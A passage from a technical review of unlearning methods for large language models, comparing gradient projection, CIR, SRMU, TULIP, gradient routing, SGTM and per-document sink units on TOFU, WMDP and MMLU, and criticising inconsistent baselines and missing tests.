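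The Turkish result is odd because that model answered only 11% of the English questions correctly before unlearning, yet unlearning the facts in English badly damaged its performance in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in different languages lead to a shared internal representation, and that the model often fails only when it has to put the answer into words. In support of this, a model taught in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when it was allowed to answer in English.

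Unlearning left the hidden states of the early and middle layers mostly unchanged and altered the later ones. Much of the change could be reversed without further training, which restored about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. The researchers tuned the test for the largest effect, so these figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical result. But the reversal used no information about the forgotten authors, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. Further training often restores forgotten answers too, which is easier to explain if the weights still hold them.

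Another argument from Xiang and colleagues is less convincing because it uses the wrong baseline. They expected successful unlearning to return the hidden states to those of the model before it learned any TOFU facts, and this didn't happen. The right comparison is TOFU's usual reference model, which was trained on the other 198 authors. The study also covers only a small number of facts, all learned in fine-tuning.

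### Changing access instead of storage

It may seem contradictory that unlearning leaves the target readable and yet damages the knowledge around it. Both can happen if an algorithm changes how the model reaches its knowledge and not the knowledge itself. Suppose a feed-forward block contributes

$$s\,(\mathbf{v}_1 + \mathbf{v}_2)$$

to the hidden state, where $\mathbf{v}_1$ encodes a fact to forget, $\mathbf{v}_2$ encodes a related fact to keep, and $s$ is the strength of a signal that their common subject sets off. If unlearning cuts $s$ from 1 to 0.1, both facts lose 90% of their influence on the answer, although neither vector has changed. A probe can still detect $\mathbf{v}_1$, because its training can make up for the weaker signal. To spare the second fact, the algorithm would have to change $\mathbf{v}_1$ or find a signal that belongs to the first fact alone.

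In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B after unlearning with DPO and gradient difference. They compared the effects of changes to the value vectors, to how strongly the model activates them, and to attention. Changes to the value vectors accounted for less than 0.1% of the difference in output scores between the unlearned and original models, which agrees with the ConceptVectors measurements. Changes in activation strength in the last few layers accounted for 80% or more, but this is weaker evidence because activations so close to the output already reflect most of what the earlier layers have computed. As unlearning went on, answers to unrelated questions also drifted further from the originals.

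Part of this change in access is a change in which words in a question most affect the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured these words before and after unlearning. On news questions that the models still answered correctly, the important words stayed much the same in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for questions they now got wrong. The paper attributes wider damage to losses that penalise every token in the forget text, including common words that the model needs everywhere.

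Dingeto's probe showed that side effects also reached the model's hidden states. After unlearning that targeted only cybersecurity, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry, though it could still read much of the knowledge in both subjects. Shared access would also explain why Ko and colleagues' most complete repair of general knowledge brought back nine in ten of the harmful answers.

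RMU's deeper part may be an exception. If some feed-forward units now produce noise instead of their original output, RMU has changed the stored knowledge as well as access to it, and any harmless knowledge that depended on those units may be gone too.

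## Comparisons of methods meant to confine the damage

To spare related knowledge, a developer can change the weight update, the training target, the retained data or the pretraining. Researchers have tried each approach and usually report better results than earlier methods, but they rarely test for the same things.

### Changing the update

Gradient projection applies the linear model's protected update to a language model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, compute the gradients of several retained examples at each step, then subtract from the forget gradient every part that lies along them. The full step is

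$$\Delta\theta = -\rho\left(P_\perp g_f + \beta\,g_r\right),$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, $P_\perp$ is the projection, $\rho$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the weight on retain training. To first order, this changes the retain loss by $-\rho\beta\|g_r\|^2$, so the loss cannot rise. Because the projection uses several gradients and not only their average, gains on one example in the batch cannot hide losses on another.

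The guarantee covers only the retained examples in the batch, and only for small steps. It doesn't protect other knowledge, and in the linear model a protected update could even harm that knowledge more than an unprotected one would.

The projection works with any gradient-based unlearning loss. The table shows extraction strength after Llama-3.2-3B unlearned 20 TOFU authors. Before unlearning, extraction strength was 0.89 on the forget set and 0.87 on the retain set. The CEU method reshapes the model's output probabilities.

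| Method | Forget set, without projection | Forget set, with projection | Retain set, without projection | Retain set, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| UNDIAL | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| CEU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

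Projection kept CEU from destroying the model and more than doubled what the model retained under UNDIAL. It made no difference with weighted gradient ascent, and even with projection, NPO reduced the model's extraction strength on the retained authors by more than three quarters.

Projection helped less with knowledge from pretraining. Zephyr-7B started at 44.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU. Gradient difference lowered these scores to 24.2% and 47.7%, or to 23.8% and 49.4% with projection. Weighted gradient ascent lowered both scores to chance level. With projection, the model scored 55.0% on MMLU but also 38.2% on cybersecurity, so projection had mostly prevented it from forgetting the targeted knowledge. This fits Chew and colleagues' argument that fine-tuned facts are easier to separate from the model's other knowledge.

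Projection adds less than 3% to running time and less than 5% to memory use, but it needs a retain set that represents what the developer wants to keep. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, look for the shared part of an update in the forget text itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and about 0.1 with updates for more distant facts, such as what diamond contains. They describe the 0.84 as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris, but it measures how much the two updates overlap, not how much knowledge the model lost.

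The update to a weight matrix is a product of the vectors that enter the matrix and the gradients that come back to it, and CIR cleans both before multiplying them. It first removes the part of each vector that lies along the average vector, leaving $\mathbf{a}'$, and then the parts along the directions in which the vectors vary most:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i.$$

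The $\mathbf{p}_i$ come from principal component analysis of the forget text, with $k = 24$ for the incoming vectors and 36 for the gradients. Directions shared by many texts probably represent grammar and general ideas such as "capital of", so what remains without them should be more specific to one fact. This assumption would fail for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which may appear in many kinds of text.

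Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning when the loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%. The two baselines, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers (which pushes hidden states away from their original directions), achieved almost no unlearning within that limit, so Sondej and Yang allowed them a 3% rise. They then attacked each model by retraining it on other facts from the same field. After the attack, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from the better baseline on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity.

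The factor of 80 mainly reflects how little the baseline achieved. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the baseline's lasting effect on biology was at most 1.25 points. CIR also had an easier task than RMU normally has on WMDP, because CIR's forget set consisted of sentences that paraphrased the facts in the test questions. When Sondej and Yang left out retain training, accuracy after the attack was still 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity. CIR takes less than three seconds of GPU time per fact.

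Sondej and Yang's experiments also suggest a link between collateral damage and suppression. In 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack, whatever the model forgot before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten, while the attack usually reversed later forgetting. Their explanation is that the later forgetting breaks general representations, which the attacker's text also uses and therefore repairs. If so, a method can remove knowledge permanently only if it avoids collateral damage. However, the early forgetting may have lasted simply because the facts that disappear first are the easiest to erase, and Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error.

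### Changing the target

RMU pushes the whole hidden state of a forget token towards a random vector. SRMU, from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, makes the push depend on which entries of the hidden state respond more to forget text than to retain text. The new target is

$$c\,\mathbf{V}\odot\mathbf{I}, \qquad I_j \propto \log\left(1 + \frac{v_{f,j}}{v_{r,j}+\epsilon}\right),$$

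where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathbf{V}$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and $v_{f,j}$ and $v_{r,j}$ are the average values of entry $j$ on forget and retain text. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the importance scores are scaled so that the largest is 1. With made-up averages of 2 and 0.5, an entry scores 1.61 before scaling. If the averages are equal it scores 0.69, and if they are reversed, 0.22. After scaling, these become 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

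In forget text, the loss pulls an entry with a low importance score towards zero rather than towards its old value, so a low score does not protect the entry. The scores help by reducing the push along features that other text needs. MMLU accuracy was 57.1% with the full method and 51.7% without the importance scores.

SRMU's main test uses the retain sets that Li and colleagues had set aside, which come from the same fields as the forget text. The paper's "20–30% overlap" refers to vocabulary. The retain and forget sets share 20.8% of single words in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity, but only 5.5% and 12.3% of consecutive word pairs. All results below are percentages for Zephyr-7B.

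| Method | Retain text | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | Wikitext | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | Wikitext | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| SRMU | Wikitext | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| RMU | Same field | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | Same field | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | Same field | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

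With Wikitext, SRMU's results are nearly the same as RMU's. With retain text from the same field, SRMU removes more biology knowledge than the other two methods, but the model still answers 38% of the questions correctly and loses six points on MMLU. Every method removes more biology knowledge and preserves a higher MMLU score with Wikitext. Retain text from the same field is meant to protect adjacent knowledge, but the paper reports no separate scores for subjects such as virology. It therefore doesn't show whether that text, despite the lower MMLU average, gave some protection to the subjects RMU harms most.

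*TULIP* changes both the target and the layer. It starts from an experiment on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors and the other only on those in the retain set. The second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the forgotten authors, presumably because many of those tokens are ordinary words. When the researchers replaced one of its hidden states with the first model's corresponding state, accuracy reached 100%. The later layers of a model that had never learned the facts could therefore decode the answer from that state. The layer at which this first worked reliably varied widely from token to token, which is a problem for methods that use one layer for every token.

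In practice a developer has no such second model. TULIP instead applies the model's final matrix to the hidden state at each layer, a technique called the logit lens. It picks the earliest layer at which the answer token ranks first and stays first in every later layer, and trains the hidden state there to be orthogonal to the matrix row for that token. The forget loss cannot change any later layer, and a retain term keeps hidden states on retained text close to their original values.

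On ten TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for LUNAR and 0.14 for RMU. TULIP and RMU both had a model utility of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for LUNAR. Utility here is average word overlap with the correct answers, not TOFU's usual composite. With 20 authors and Llama-3.2-3B, however, TULIP's forget quality was 0.16, lower than LUNAR's 0.37.

Choosing the layer separately for each token also improved forget quality for three older losses, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, and raised their utility from between 0.80 and 0.88 to about 0.94, although each result comes from a single run. Keeping the forget loss away from the last layers seems to prevent much of the damage to general answers.

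It is less clear whether TULIP removes the facts. Forget quality stayed high when the questions were reworded (0.81) and when the weights were rounded to 8 bits (0.92), but it fell to 0.30 at 4 bits. The forgetting therefore depends partly on weight changes too small to survive rounding to 4 bits. TULIP also trains against the logit lens, which Lee, Kim and Jo found can miss knowledge that later layers can still use.

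### Choosing retained examples near the target

If damage is worst close to the forget set, retain training should concentrate there. *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) ranks the retained examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's representation space and draws each one with a probability proportional to

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{m}\right),$$

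where $m$ is the number of examples that count as neighbours. With $\beta = 2$, for instance, the model would see the closest example almost three times as often as a distant one. The ranking takes one pass over the retain set and needs no updating, because it hardly changed during training.

This sampling is part of a larger method that uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals and penalise words that reveal the target fact. The paper added the components one at a time, which shows the effect of sampling separately. It tested Llama-3-8B on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Scores measure overlap with the correct answers, and the questions that test retained knowledge are about neighbours of the target.

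| Model | All forget questions | Adversarial forget questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbourhood sampling | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbourhood sampling | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Neighbourhood sampling recovered about a quarter of the lost neighbouring knowledge and left the overall forget score almost unchanged. But with both algorithms, adversarial questions elicited more of the targeted knowledge. Protecting the neighbouring knowledge may have preserved some indirect ways of eliciting the target.

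The result seems to conflict with the SRMU experiments, where nearby retain text made results worse. One likely reason is that RMU and its variants push the hidden state of every token in the forget text, including ordinary words that also appear in the retain text. Here the forget signal falls mainly on refusals and the words that reveal a fact. Running RMU with neighbourhood sampling would be an easy way to test this explanation.

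### Preparing for removal during pretraining

Data filtering leaves the unwanted text out of pretraining, which avoids the problem of separating knowledge afterwards, but it depends on good labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it discards more than 8% of the training data. Gradient routing collects a subject in weights that the developer later deletes. It is meant to work with poorer labels, because those weights also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject.

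In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland. When some of those stories were unlabeled, routing caused more forgetting than filtering, even after the model was retrained on 64 stories from the forget set. With perfect labels, filtering was the most durable method, and routing matched RMU only after Cloud and colleagues corrected for its damage to the rest of the model. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

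They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR". Deleting the chosen units raised the loss by 1.69 nats on WMDP's biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and a short retraining on two biology documents, the increase was 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. The remaining effect is selective but small, as it multiplies perplexity on biology by 1.2.

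SGTM, the later version, masks gradients throughout training when the goal is removal. Shilov and colleagues compared it with two data filters in the 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter left out biology, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. At any level of loss on the other subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. Its final loss on the three adjacent sciences was between those of the two filters.

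The method made the model slightly worse at general subjects, by about as much as wasting 5% of the training compute would. Filtering made it better at them because it freed compute for other text.

One study measured robustness to missing labels in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about one million. Under filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. This leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that is a very narrow range from which to predict how large models would behave.

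SGTM resisted relearning much better than RMU and about as well as filtering. Retraining on a mixture of biology and other text restored the original biology loss after 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 for both the strict filter and SGTM. Much of the knowledge RMU had hidden was evidently still in the weights, whereas the other models had to learn most of their biology from the new text.

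*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that extra compute lowers the loss on the filtered subject more slowly in filtered models than in ordinary ones, so filtering becomes more effective with scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) routes each subject into its own removable module, so one training run gives the equivalent of many filtered models. Its results stayed close to those of filtering across scales. The modules also did better than low-rank adapters when only part of the data was labeled, though this benefit needs further study, according to the paper.

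### A switch for every document

Reserving weights for each subject becomes impractical if any document might have to be removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give every source its own combination of units from a common pool. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each feed-forward block, 500 units are active for all text, and each article also activates a random 100 of 8,000 "sink" units. Every article updates the shared units, and these updates interfere with facts that appear in only one article. The sinks receive far fewer conflicting updates, so they learn such facts first, and training then does little to store them in the shared units.

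To unlearn an article, the developer stops using that article's combination of sinks. In tests, this closely matched retraining without the article. The model lost facts it could have learned only there and kept facts that appeared in other articles or that it could infer. NPO and gradient ascent damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as facts in the target article. The design did not measurably reduce accuracy on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

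Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, assigning one combination of sinks to the books. With those sinks turned off, the model relearned the books at about the same speed as a model that had never seen them. An ordinary model relearned them within ten training steps after NPO.

These tests switch the sinks off but leave their weights in place. This may be enough for a company that runs the model itself, but anyone who has the weights could switch the sinks back on, so it is suppression by the usual definition. Permanent deletion means setting the sinks to zero, but about 75,000 articles share each sink. Deleting one article's sinks would remove an average of 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After 50 deletions, the remaining articles would have lost about 47% of theirs. A larger pool of sinks would slow this loss.

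All the pretraining methods require a developer to know in advance what someone will want removed, or at least how the training data should be divided for removal. SGTM needs labels for biology before training begins. Ghosal and colleagues' method doesn't require guessing which article will have to go, but a request to forget one person may involve hundreds of articles, and the shared units are designed to keep any fact that appears in many articles, as hazardous biology does. Applying any of these methods to an existing model would mean pretraining it again.

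### Baselines and missing tests

In each of these papers, the researchers who proposed a method also chose and tuned the methods they compared it with. The effect is visible because several of these teams ran RMU on the same model, Zephyr-7B.

| Source of the RMU result | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 31.2 | 57.1 |
| SRMU paper | 28.8 | 56.9 |
| *TULIP* | 45.2 | 51.2 |

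TULIP scored 37.0% on biology and 52.8% on MMLU, which beats RMU's results in TULIP's own comparison but falls well short of RMU's results in the other two. SimNPO's results vary in the same way. It lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 26.8% in TULIP's tests but only to 41.9% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, with nearly equal MMLU scores. Such differences are larger than most of the improvements reported for the new methods.

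The papers also differ in whether they looked for damage near the target and how hard they tried to bring the knowledge back.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Test of nearby knowledge | Hardest test of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | 8 billion | Retained TOFU authors | Detecting traces of the forget set |
| CIR | 8 billion | None, only Wikitext loss | Retraining on related facts |
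| SRMU | 7 billion | None, only the MMLU average | Multiple-choice questions |
| TULIP | 8 billion | Retained authors and contracts | Rewording and rounding |
| Neighbourhood sampling | 8 billion | Questions about neighbours | Adversarial questions |
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion | None, only ordinary text | Retraining on two documents |
| SGTM | 0.25 billion | Medicine, chemistry, earth sciences | Retraining on biology |
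| Sinks for each source | 1 billion | Facts in similar articles | Retraining on part of the books |

Only SGTM and the sinks passed both a test of nearby knowledge and a retraining attack, but they were tried on models far smaller than those in commercial use. Among the methods for existing models, CIR has the best evidence of durable forgetting, but Sondej and Yang did not measure whether the model kept its knowledge of ordinary biology. To find out how much of the pretraining methods' advantage a careful update can match, researchers could run CIR on the unfiltered Wikipedia model and then repeat SGTM's tests of adjacent sciences and relearning.
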